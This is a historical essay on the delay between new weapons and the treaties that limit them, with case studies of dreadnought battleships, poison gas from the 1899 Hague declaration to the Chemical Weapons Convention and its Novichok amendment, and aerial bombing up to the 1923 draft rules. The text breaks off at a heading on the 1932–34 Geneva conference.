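# How Long Arms Control Has Lagged Behind New Weapons, and What Faster Weapons Development Would Change

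## How the delay between a weapon and its rules is measured

Arms control is states' effort to limit by agreement the weapons they build, keep or use. It has usually come late. Modern battleships, nuclear weapons and missiles with several warheads all spread before the states that had them accepted any limit, though a few weapons, including poison gas, came under a rule before any army had used them in battle. How long does the delay last, what happens during it, and what ends it? Its length matters more if weapons development speeds up, because more would change in the same number of years.

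The lag is the time between a weapon's introduction and the first agreement that limits it and binds the states that have it. Introduction means the first successful test or the first use in war, whichever came first. The lag has two parts. Waiting time runs from introduction until delegates of the main possessors meet with authority to settle a limit on the weapon, and negotiating time runs from that meeting to signature. A long waiting time suggests that governments did not yet want a limit, while a long negotiating time suggests that they wanted one but had trouble agreeing on terms, perhaps on definitions, numbers, or verification (the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement).

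### Three kinds of rule

Limits on use belong to the law of war. A use ban forbids states from using a weapon in war but leaves them free to make and store it. Keeping a stock can help enforce the ban. Keefer (2016), in *The Second Hague Peace Conference*, notes that a state with a stock can deter an enemy from breaking the rule because it can retaliate.

Arms control in the narrower sense limits the number or type of weapons. States keep the weapon but accept a ceiling on how many they have, or on how large or powerful each may be. Hautecouverture explains in *Arms Control History*, a course for the European Union, that such a treaty aims less to remove a weapon than to make rivals predictable to each other. Abolition, or disarmament, goes furthest, with a possession ban that forbids states to make or keep the weapon at all.

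One weapon can have several lags. The first ban on using chemical weapons and the treaty abolishing them came almost a century apart, so a figure for the lag means little unless the reader knows which of the two it refers to.

Many of the early rules came out of the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first in the hope of halting an arms race. The conferences codified the laws of war, and in 1899 delegates also adopted declarations against gas shells, expanding bullets and explosives dropped from balloons. The conferences passed only resolutions on the size of armies and navies. The 1899 text, in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a restriction of military spending as "extremely desirable" but did not commit any country to one.

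### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty has several dates that could count as its start. Negotiators adopt a text and governments sign it, but under the definitions in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature that is subject to ratification does not yet bind the state to the treaty. It only obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Governments then deposit their ratifications with a state or organisation that acts as keeper of the treaty. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, and its own terms determine when that happens. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require those of particular states.

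These dates can be far apart, and some of the events never happen. SALT II, the American-Soviet treaty of 1979 on missiles and bombers, never entered into force, although both sides respected its terms, according to Hautecouverture. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970, but West Germany ratified it only in 1975, and France and China did not join for decades (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

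The simplest workable convention is to end the lag at signature, provided the agreement later entered into force for the main possessors, and to report the time from signature to entry into force separately. A treaty like SALT II, which never entered into force, does not end a lag, even if it did some good. Five dates then describe any case: introduction, first formal proposal, start of serious negotiation, signature and entry into force.

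### A worked example: the *Dreadnought*

Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* on 10 February 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships had combined a few heavy guns with many lighter ones, and its steam turbines made it the fastest battleship in the world. It made older battleships, including Britain's own, obsolete almost at once. The Washington Naval Treaty put the first agreed limits on such ships sixteen years later, in 1922.

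| Stage | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (launch) | 10 February 1906 | – |
| First proposal | 27 July 1906 | 5½ months |
| Start of serious negotiation | 12 November 1921 | 15 years 9 months |
| Signature | 6 February 1922 | 4 days short of 16 years |
| Entry into force | 17 August 1923 | 17½ years |

A warship has no exact equivalent of a bomb's first test. The closest for HMS Dreadnought is its sea trials in October 1906, but this report dates the ship's introduction from its launch, because the launch set other navies racing to catch up. Counting from the trials instead would shorten every delay measured for the ship by eight months.

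The first proposal came quickly. In Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1906-7* (1906), part of the official record of the British Parliament, Edmund Robertson, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, said that Britain would begin three dreadnoughts that year instead of four. The next year it would plan for two, and add a third only if the proposals for reducing armaments at the coming Hague conference proved "abortive". Arthur Lee, for the opposition, asked who would decide the relative strength of the great powers' fleets and how the decision would be enforced. He also mentioned a suspicion abroad that a world-wide empire wanted to restrict the legitimate growth of its rivals. The suspicion had some basis, since Robertson had defended the cuts on the ground that the navy's strength was "overwhelming", and a country in that position gains from a freeze.

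Germany did not take up the offer. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that the German chancellor, Prince Bülow, told parliament in the spring of 1907 that his government had looked for a formula for limiting armaments and could not find one. At The Hague that August, the British delegate, Sir Edward Fry, moved a resolution in favour of further study. He also offered to exchange building programmes each year with any power willing to do the same, according to *The Peace Conference*, a press report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. The conference adopted the resolution but left the naval race unresolved. Keefer quotes the conference's Russian president, Nelidov, as remarking that Britain was merely "giving expression to its own preoccupations".

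Dating the start of negotiation to that conference seems wrong, because it would shorten the waiting time to sixteen months, lengthen the negotiating time to more than fourteen years, and make the episode look like a long, hard bargain over ships. The conference passed a resolution in favour of more study, which is not a bargain, and a building race with occasional reassurances followed. In August 1909, a member of Parliament asked whether the Foreign Secretary still believed a German declaration that Germany would not have thirteen ships of the *Dreadnought* type before the end of 1912 (Hansard, 1909).

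War then removed Germany, one of the two main competitors. On 21 June 1919 German sailors sank most of their own surrendered fleet at Scapa Flow, in Scotland. No other navy was limited by this, and a new race was already forming among the victors. The United States and Japan had kept building capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers), and a plan President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 would have carried the American fleet past the British. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, name money as the main reason the race stopped. France and Italy had war damage to repair. The American economy had fallen into recession, and the new president, Warren Harding, saw a political benefit in limiting arms. Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought a limit would also shrink the American fleet that threatened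 Japanese interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Once the powers wanted an agreement, they needed 86 days to reach one, about 1.5 per cent of the lag. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each when they replace their fleets, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limits new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, forbids the powers to begin any for ten years. The powers' motives were not all peaceful. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer counts the tonnage ratio among the ways Britain and the United States used arms control to keep an advantage over Japan. He counts the treaty's limits on fortified Pacific bases as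 an attempt to make attack harder for everyone.

Battleships had grown so much during sixteen years of unrestricted building that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed a single ship roughly twice the displacement of the *Dreadnought*. The Royal Navy had sold the *Dreadnought*, which displaced about 18,000 tons, for scrap six months before the conference opened.

The treaty took another eighteen months to enter into force, more than six times as long as the talks. The United States Senate gave its consent within eight weeks of signature, but the treaty could take effect only when all the powers had deposited their ratifications. On 9 July 1923 a British minister could report little more than a favourable vote in the French Chamber (Hansard, 1923). Three weeks later, Hansard records, every power had ratified and only the deposit in Washington remained. UK Parliament's *Treaty between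 the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922) dates entry into force to 17 August 1923.

Other dates give quite different lags. Ending the count at the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in June 1919, would cut the lag to thirteen years, but the victors imposed that treaty on a defeated state and kept their own battleships without limit, so it did not bind the states that had the weapon. The Tsar's government had proposed a conference on reducing "excessive armaments" in August 1898, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported. The government's circular of January 1899 called for a stop to all improvements in naval warfare, a proposal The Spectator found "still unexplained" and the Austrian press dismissed as unpractical. Taken literally, it would have outlawed the *Dreadnought* seven years before its launch. It seems more sensible to count only proposals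 that concern the weapon in question, not armaments in general.

### Rules that come first, and rules that fail

The lag is negative when states agree on a rule before a weapon is introduced. The standard examples are the 1899 declarations on gas shells and on explosives dropped from balloons. Delegates were already disputing in 1907 whether such rules could work. Keefer reports that British and Austro-Hungarian delegates, among others, believed law could lead technology and stop a weapon early in its development, while the Italian delegate De Robilant held that nobody could halt scientific progress and that law could only follow it. Both sides had a point, because governments most easily give up weapons their armed forces do not yet depend on, but for the same reason an early signature requires little sacrifice and shows little about what they will do once the weapon is useful.

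The Washington treaty also capped aircraft carriers, and this early limit seems to have encouraged their development. Carriers were so new that Article VIII classed every existing one as experimental, and the caps were far above what any navy then had. Navies had filled their battleship allowance but used little of their carrier allowance, so they put effort and spare hulls into carriers. Somogyi and Blanton credit these clauses with a significant part in the carrier's later rise.

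The date a treaty is signed is weak evidence of its effect. States may stay out of the agreement, let it lapse, break it in wartime, or keep it and compete in weapons it does not limit. After the Washington treaty of 1922, the naval powers kept competing in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle limits on these ships, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited them only briefly. The drafters of the Washington treaty had expected technology to change, and Article XXI provided for a new conference after eight years to consider those changes, but they could do less about political change. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew the limits, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. It had been in force for a little over thirteen years, which was shorter than the delay before it took effect.

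American Foreign Relations, a reference work, judges that states have generally honoured agreements in which they felt a mutual interest. It also judges that before the Second World War military attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, were the first to spot most of the evasions that came to light. A short lag does not guarantee an effective rule, though, and an effective rule can come late. Some cases also lack the later dates. Where no agreement yet binds the states that possess a weapon, the lag is still open and is counted up to December 2026.

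## Chemical weapons: a ban in 1899, gas in 1915, abolition from 1997

States restricted the use of poison gas almost sixteen years before the first major gas attack, but the rule did not prevent the attack. They agreed on a broader ban on using gas ten years later, and agreed to abolish gas weapons nearly seventy years after that.

### A ban on shells that nobody had

On 29 July 1899, delegates at The Hague signed *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in which the powers promised not to use any projectile "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars among states that had accepted it, and it lapsed as soon as a state that had not accepted it joined either side.

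Delegates agreed easily because no country had to give anything up. Gas shells were not yet a standard weapon, and the delegates wanted some results from a conference that was failing to limit armies and navies. The political scientist Richard Price writes in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that a ban on something no one yet had did not seem to matter much.

The United States cast the only vote against. Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, a study for the US Army, reports that the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, thought it illogical to be squeamish about gas when every navy was free to torpedo a ship at midnight and drown several hundred men. Secretary of State John Hay had instructed him to leave American inventors unrestricted, since a future weapon might prove more humane and more effective than any in the arsenal. Because the United States stayed out, the declaration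 lapsed under its own terms no later than April 1917, when the Americans entered the First World War.

The same conference adopted a convention on land warfare that prohibited "poison or poisoned arms", however delivered. On paper this rule was wider than the gas declaration. But the legal historian Miloš Vec surveyed what European lawyers wrote about it before 1914 and found that they had in mind poisoned wells, food and weapons, and that hardly any of them discussed gas. His survey is a chapter in Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017). The second Hague conference, in 1907, left the gas declaration unchanged.

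### Cylinders instead of shells

The first gases used in the war were irritants, and they had little effect. French soldiers fired tear-gas grenades from August 1914, but the gas blew away in the open. On 27 October German gunners fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who did not notice they were under chemical attack. On 31 January 1915 the Germans fired more than 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions at Bolimów, in Poland, but the cold kept the liquid from vaporising.

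The German programme exploited two weak points in the 1899 wording, "sole object" and "projectiles". According to Heller, the General Staff's only guideline to its chemists was to get round the Hague declaration. The shell they designed for Bolimów held seven pounds of tear gas and an explosive charge. Because it also threw splinters, its makers could argue that spreading gas was not its sole object. When the shells failed, the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing gas without projectiles. Soldiers would dig commercial gas cylinders into the front line, wait for the right wind and open the valves. Haber chose chlorine, which German industry already made in bulk.

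By 10 March 1915 a German pioneer regiment had installed 5,730 cylinders opposite the French lines at Ypres, where it waited six weeks for a suitable wind. On the evening of 22 April it released an estimated 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine along about seven kilometres of front, according to Arms Control Law's *First modern chemical warfare* (2013). Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap more than four miles wide. The German command had planned the attack as an experiment and had no reserves ready to exploit it. Its infantry had only cotton wadding over their faces and did not want to follow the cloud far. Germany made eight more chlorine attacks in the following month, but by then the defenders had crude masks and held their lines.

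Germany argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, calls this "hair-splitting", which is fair, but the argument fitted the declaration's text. It is harder to say how much the text influenced the choice of weapon, because Vec reports that historians have found no document setting out the commanders' motive and that the surviving legal arguments date from after the attack. In 1923 Haber told a parliamentary inquiry that General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of staff, had apparently checked the legality himself. Haber also had a purely military reason for using cylinders, because shells could not deliver enough gas to cause casualties. The German army might well have released the gas at Ypres even if the declaration had covered cylinders.

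Later events also count against blaming the declaration's wording alone. British troops released chlorine from cylinders at Loos in September 1915, after their commander warned that a lack of gas would damage morale. From 1916, the armies moved away from cylinders, which depended on the wind, and fired most of the war's gas in artillery and mortar rounds, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. These were the weapons the delegates of 1899 had in mind. German lawyers later argued that the shells' main purpose was to disable the enemy and that spreading gas was only the means. On that reading, the declaration could not have covered any shell. Both sides also claimed to be retaliating for the other's breach, a defence that makes sense only if the rule was binding.

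Because the 1899 ban was worded around a delivery method, the first side to use gas could argue that it had not broken the ban. Once one side had used gas, the other cared more about being able to respond than about any treaty. There was little official protest. Vec found that international law was "almost inaudible" between governments on this subject during the war, and the International Committee of the Red Cross did not appeal to the belligerents to stop until February 1918. By the armistice, gas had killed or wounded about 496,000 soldiers from France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

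### The Geneva Protocol

The first postwar bans applied only to the defeated states. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, and the other defeated states had to accept similar terms, while the victors kept their own stocks.

The Washington conference of 1921–22, which limited battleships, also took up gas, and its experts came close to legalising it. A subcommittee reported on 6 January 1922 that research into new gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised", and that limits on manufacture were impossible because several war gases had growing uses in peacetime industry. It thought the only practicable rule was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, as with high explosive, and to set no limit on its use against soldiers. According to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on the website The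 Trench, the American delegation overruled its own experts, citing public opinion and the judgement of the US Navy's General Board. On the day of the report, Elihu Root, a member of the delegation, proposed a full ban on use in language taken from the Treaty of Versailles. The conference accepted the ban as part of a separate treaty on submarines and gas, which never entered into force.

Its wording survived in a protocol that a conference on the arms trade in Geneva adopted on 17 June 1925. The protocol prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous liquids, materials and devices. The negotiators added bacteriological warfare. They also dropped any mention of how the gas reaches its target, which closed the gap that the Germans had used at Ypres.

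The Geneva Protocol still banned only the use of chemical weapons, as Maskell points out in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* (2026), and it has no provisions for verification. Many governments joined with reservations that released them from the ban towards any state that broke it. Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) concludes in its notes that these reservations turned the protocol into a pledge not to use gas first.

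About forty states ratified the protocol within a decade. The United States, which had done the most to rescue the ban in 1922, did not ratify until 1975. The New York Review of Books describes a lobby of Chemical Warfare Service officers, chemists, manufacturers and veterans who considered gas a humane weapon and prevented the Senate from approving the protocol. They based their case on casualty figures. Britain's official count was 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom about 3.3 per cent died, a far lower death rate than for shell and bullet wounds. Opponents answered that the statistics left out long-term injuries and the way the victims suffered.

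Whether countries observed the protocol depended a great deal on whom they were fighting. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties. Japan used gas in China from 1937; it had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. Iraq, a party since 1931, used gas against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. In each case the victims had little protection and no comparable means of retaliation. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had large stocks of gas, but neither used it on the battlefield. Price attributes Hitler's restraint largely to fear of retaliation.

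Price also sees a double standard. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), he writes that governments long tolerated the use of gas outside the industrialised world with little comment, and that their response to Iraq's use of it in the 1980s was similarly tepid. The protocol had no inspectors and no procedure for punishing a breach, so its effect depended on whether other governments chose to react.

### Abolition and the general purpose criterion

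The experts of 1922 had identified a real obstacle to a possession ban. Chlorine, the gas used at Ypres, also purifies water and is used to make many industrial products. A treaty could not sensibly forbid states to have it, but a list of only substances with no civilian use would leave it out. Any list would also leave out whatever chemists invented next.

After 1925, technical committees of the League of Nations worked on how to define a chemical weapon, and a full definition appeared in a draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34. It classed a chemical as a weapon according to the purpose for which someone makes, keeps or uses it, whatever the substance. Lawyers now call this the general purpose criterion. The conference collapsed without adopting the treaty as Japan invaded China and Europe rearmed.

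After the Second World War, nuclear weapons took most of the attention. American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam led the UN General Assembly to call for a stronger Geneva Protocol in the late 1960s. Negotiators then separated germ weapons from chemical ones, and germ weapons got their own treaty in the early 1970s. Talks on chemical weapons moved slowly until the United States presented a full draft treaty in 1984. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, a chapter of an online course, credits that draft and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran for the faster pace that followed. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, governments began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

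Article II applies the general purpose criterion. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients from which chemists make them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", in the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against gas, and the types and quantities must fit the purpose claimed. A state that holds a toxic chemical therefore needs a permitted reason. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when soldiers release it to choke people. This is why the use of chlorine in Syria broke the convention although chlorine appears on none of its lists, as Chemistry World notes. A nerve agent invented next year would also be illegal from the day its makers intended it as a weapon. Neither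 the cylinder argument nor the "sole object" argument could get around this definition.

A definition based on intention is hard to check because inspectors cannot measure what a chemical is meant for. The convention therefore combines the general ban with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, Schedule 2 covers those with some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale. States must declare activities and facilities that involve listed chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, sends inspectors. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the ban also covers unlisted toxic chemicals intended as weapons.

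Eight states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent. The convention required its parties to destroy their stockpiles within ten years, with an extension of up to five (NACWC, *Information About the Convention*), so the final deadline was 2012. The United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023), eleven years after that deadline and more than a century after Ypres. By April 2024 the convention had 193 parties.

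Inspectors could verify the destruction of all the stocks that states declared, which is a large achievement, but this does not rule out hidden stocks. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under pressure after a sarin attack, and the OPCW has dealt ever since with accusations that Syria went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of having hidden weapons programmes that dated from the 1970s.

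### How long it took to update a list

The accusation against Russia followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter, who were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. Both survived. A few months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same agent. It was a Novichok, a nerve agent from one of several families that the Soviet Union had developed from the 1970s on. Russia denied any part in the attack and said it had never made such agents.

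The CWC's original schedules listed no Novichok agents. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other states' attention to a new class of poison. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, then published the structures in a memoir. Even so, the schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020 (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout that period under the general purpose criterion, but states did not have to declare work on one, and the OPCW had no routine right to inspect it.

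The amendment went through these steps:

| Date | Step | Time since the Salisbury attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two Novichok families | 7½ months |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia makes a rival proposal in five parts | 9 months |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the three-state proposal | 10 months |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends both proposals to the conference of all parties | 13 months |
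| September 2019 | Russia drops the most disputed part of its proposal | 18 months |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals by consensus | almost 21 months |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 27 months |

Thirteen months from proposal to adoption is quick for a first change to the treaty, with the accused state among the negotiators. Russia's proposal also affected the other side, because it added carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. But the delay was about a decade if measured from the publication of the structures, and more than forty years if measured from the start of the Soviet work.

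The new list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the amended schedule did not cover. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that one known family of agents was still missing from the list, and had urged the parties to add it. Costanzi (2020) tentatively identified the Navalny agent as a member of that family or a close relative. Using it was still illegal, because the convention's prohibition does not depend on a list. The convention therefore handles new agents better than the 1899 declaration did, since any list will lag behind what chemists can make, however promptly diplomats revise it.

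### Did the broken ban matter?

Price argues that the 1899 declaration changed how people judged gas after 1915, though he does not claim that it restrained anybody that year. Critics condemned other weapons for particular uses, such as shelling civilians or firing on the shipwrecked, whereas any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers in trenches. Price attributes much of that difference to the existing ban, which had put gas in a separate legal category before armies grew used to it. Negotiators at Versailles, Washington and Geneva could then each present their rule as confirming an older one.

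Gas remained a separate category of weapon because it was rarely used. Soldiers and civilians got used to constant bombing, while gas stayed strange and frightening. Price thinks the reasons for its absence hardly mattered. When American senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used such weapons, and no one present knew why. Luck also played a part. Price asks whether Britain would have used gas against a German landing, or the United States in the Pacific if the war there had lasted longer.

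He also argues that a norm can survive a breach, depending on how the violator explains itself and how others respond. In Syria in 2013, the government and the rebels both denied having used gas, which suggests that neither thought it could defend doing so. Foreign governments reacted far more strongly to the gas attack there than they had to some 100,000 earlier deaths from other weapons. The political scientist John Mueller had questioned whether gas is worse than an assault rifle. Price replies that the ban is worth keeping even if gas is no worse.

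A simpler rival account is that states gave up gas because it was not much use to them. Mattox offers a version of this view. Gas depends on wind and weather, and a change of wind can blow it back on the side that released it. Masks and protective suits blunt its effect, and it is dangerous to store and transport. Great powers, which had other weapons for the same purpose, may have found gas more trouble than it was worth and then claimed the moral credit. Ypres supports this account, since the most successful surprise of the gas war gained only a few miles of ground, and a new stalemate set in as soon as the defenders had wet cloth over their mouths.

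Price replies, first, that military opinion was never unanimous. During the Second World War Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the US Army called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese cave defences in the Pacific, yet the United States did not use it, although it was not a party to the Geneva Protocol. Second, Price argues that most weapons are clumsy at first and improve as armies invest in them, and that the stigma interrupted this process for gas. There is some evidence for this in Germany, where, according to sources he cites, legal restraints were part of the reason chemical weapons received low priority in the allocation of resources. If so, the ban is partly responsible for the low usefulness of gas, which therefore cannot fully explain the ban.

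The two accounts fit different cases. Between well-equipped armies, masks and the fear of retaliation seem enough to explain restraint without any taboo. They do much less to explain why, in many wars, states with chemical weapons did not use them against enemies that had neither masks nor gas. Iraq and Syria showed that gas could be useful in those conditions. Price's case is strongest for these wars, although nobody can show how often a government seriously considered gas and rejected it because of the norm. The claim that the 1899 ban caused the taboo is weaker than the claim that the taboo exists, because revulsion against poison is much older than 1899 and the experience of 1915–18 might have produced a ban without any earlier text.

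### Dates and lags

The most sensible date of introduction is 22 April 1915, when the first effective gas attack took place at Ypres. Starting from the ineffective French grenades of August 1914 would add eight months to each positive lag. The 1899 declaration came 15 years and 9 months before Ypres, a negative lag, but it covered only gas shells, and Germany could argue that it did not apply to the attack. The bans on using gas by any means of delivery and on possessing it came later.

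| Stage | Use ban (Geneva Protocol) | Possession ban (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 22 April 1915 | 22 April 1915 |
| First formal proposal | February 1918, Red Cross appeal | 1932–34, disarmament conference |
| Start of serious negotiation | 12 November 1921 | 1984 |
| Signature | 17 June 1925 | January 1993 |
| Entry into force | state by state, on ratification | 29 April 1997 |
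| Waiting time | 6 years 7 months | about 69 years |
| Negotiating time | 3 years 7 months | about 9 years |
| Lag | 10 years 2 months | 77 years 9 months |

The Treaty of Versailles bound only the defeated powers, and the Washington treaty of 1922 never took effect, so neither counts as the end of either lag. The least certain date is 1984, used here as the start of negotiations. Diplomats had discussed a chemical treaty for years before then, and an earlier start would move several years from waiting time to negotiating time without changing the total. The convention took a little over four years to go from signature to entry into force, and its parties took another twenty-six to destroy the declared stocks.

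## Aerial bombing: a ban that expired before the first raid

In 1899, four years before the first aeroplane flew, states agreed to ban dropping bombs from the air for five years. The ban had lapsed by 1911, when an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in war. The first treaty that limits bombing and binds most states with large air forces dates from 1977. It restricts what air crews may attack but does not limit the aircraft themselves.

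### A ban with an end date

On 29 July 1899, delegates at The Hague signed both the declaration on gas shells and *Declaration (IV,1)*, in which the powers agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Like the gas declaration, it applied only in wars among its parties. Its wording was broad enough to cover aircraft not yet built, but the ban lasted only five years.

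Russia had proposed a permanent ban, and a subcommittee at first voted for one. In 1899 it would not have deprived armies of any useful weapon, because a free balloon went wherever the wind took it. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a study of the conference debates, found only a handful of earlier attempts to bomb from balloons, all failures. At Venice in 1849 the Austrians released small unmanned balloons carrying bombs, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines.

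Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapon they were about to ban permanently. He thought a steerable airship might concentrate destruction at the points that mattered and so spare lives elsewhere, and he asked for the ban to be limited to five years. France and Britain supported him, and the Russian delegate, who wanted at least ten years, gave way to make the vote unanimous. Some delegates had humane motives. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael objected to "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky". But a humane objection supports a permanent ban, and the larger powers wanted only a pause. They had reason to think better aircraft were close, since Count Zeppelin was building his first airship and the US Army had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 towards an aeroplane that could carry a man.

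The ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and expired on 4 September 1905, according to the ratification record in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain never joined, although its delegate had backed the five-year version. The only war between parties in those years was the one between Russia and Japan, and it did not test the ban because both armies' only aircraft were tethered observation balloons.

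### The renewal of 1907

By the time the second Hague conference met, the airship had become a weapon. According to Royse's figures, the French airship *Patrie* could carry 1,000 pounds of bombs to a target 140 miles away. The French had shown in trials in 1905, the year the ban expired, that bombing from an airship was feasible.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban, and the conference adopted a British version that would last until the close of a third peace conference. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists 27 signatories, of which 15 ratified. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to accept the ban. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, and Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. Because the ban applied only between parties, Britain gained a promise from Switzerland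 and El Salvador but none from France or Germany. The third conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, according to the introduction to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907) on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database.

In 1899 the continental powers accepted the ban and Britain did not, but in 1907 their positions reversed. Royse attributes the change to air strength. France led the world in airships and Germany was catching up, while Britain relied on a navy that could not stop an airship. Most small states could not afford an air fleet and wanted the ban. Germany offered to accept it if every great power did, which a German jurist cited by Royse took as a polite refusal. Russia, which had proposed the original ban, now had its own air programme, and its delegate argued that bombs would hardly do more damage than modern artillery. The Italian delegate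 De Robilant predicted that the leaders in airships would not give up their advantage. He proposed to ban bombing only from balloons without steering or a crew, which would have protected Venice without restricting Italy's own airships.

France proposed a different rule. Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare already forbade armies to attack or bombard undefended towns, villages and buildings. The conference added the words "by whatever means" to cover attack from the air. The amended article bound more of the great powers than the declaration did, but it also implied that aircraft could bomb any defended town. The distinction made sense for an army, which has no reason to shell a town it can enter. But aircraft cannot occupy a city, and a city far behind the front has no opposing army to let in. The Peace Palace Library's *Air warfare and international law bibliographic overview*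 notes that no international rule prohibited indiscriminate bombardment of non-combatants in defended places.

### Tripoli and London

Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya in 1911. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew from Tripoli and dropped four small bombs by hand on Ottoman camps at Ain Zara and Tajura. The 1899 ban had expired six years earlier, and Italy had not signed the renewal. A longer term would not have helped, because the Ottoman Empire had signed both declarations without ratifying either, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

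A few months later some two hundred British public figures, including Thomas Hardy, Arthur Conan Doyle and H. G. Wells, appealed against armed airships. According to Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010), the magazine *Flight* replied with a fable in which wise elders beg the inventor of the stone axe to destroy it in the name of humanity.

German airships first bombed London on 31 May 1915, and German aeroplanes followed in 1917. A daylight raid on 13 June 1917 killed 162 people. Over the war, German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. British and French aircraft also bombed German towns. London had guns and troops, so Germany could argue that the city was a defended place under Article 25.

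### The draft rules of 1923

The Washington conference that limited battleships also asked a commission of lawyers to review the law of air warfare. The American jurist John Bassett Moore chaired the commission, which met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 with representatives of the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Under their draft, which appears in lagen.nu's *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy* (1923), the legality of bombing depended on the target rather than on whether a town was defended. Article 22 forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed attacks only on military objectives, such as troops, depots, arms factories and transport lines in military use, and forbade the bombing of towns away from the fighting on land. If a crew could not hit an objective without indiscriminately bombing civilians,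 it could not attack.

Alexander (2007) traces this distinction between military and civilian to the First World War. She argues that before the war, lawyers saw the people of an enemy state as citizens who shared its fate and deserved little protection. The war made these people targets, and it also produced the idea of a vulnerable civilian population.

No government adopted the draft. It was demanding for its time, because crews flying at night could rarely be sure of hitting anything smaller than a town, and many air force officers thought bombers were most valuable for striking the enemy's cities.

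### Geneva, 1932 to 1934

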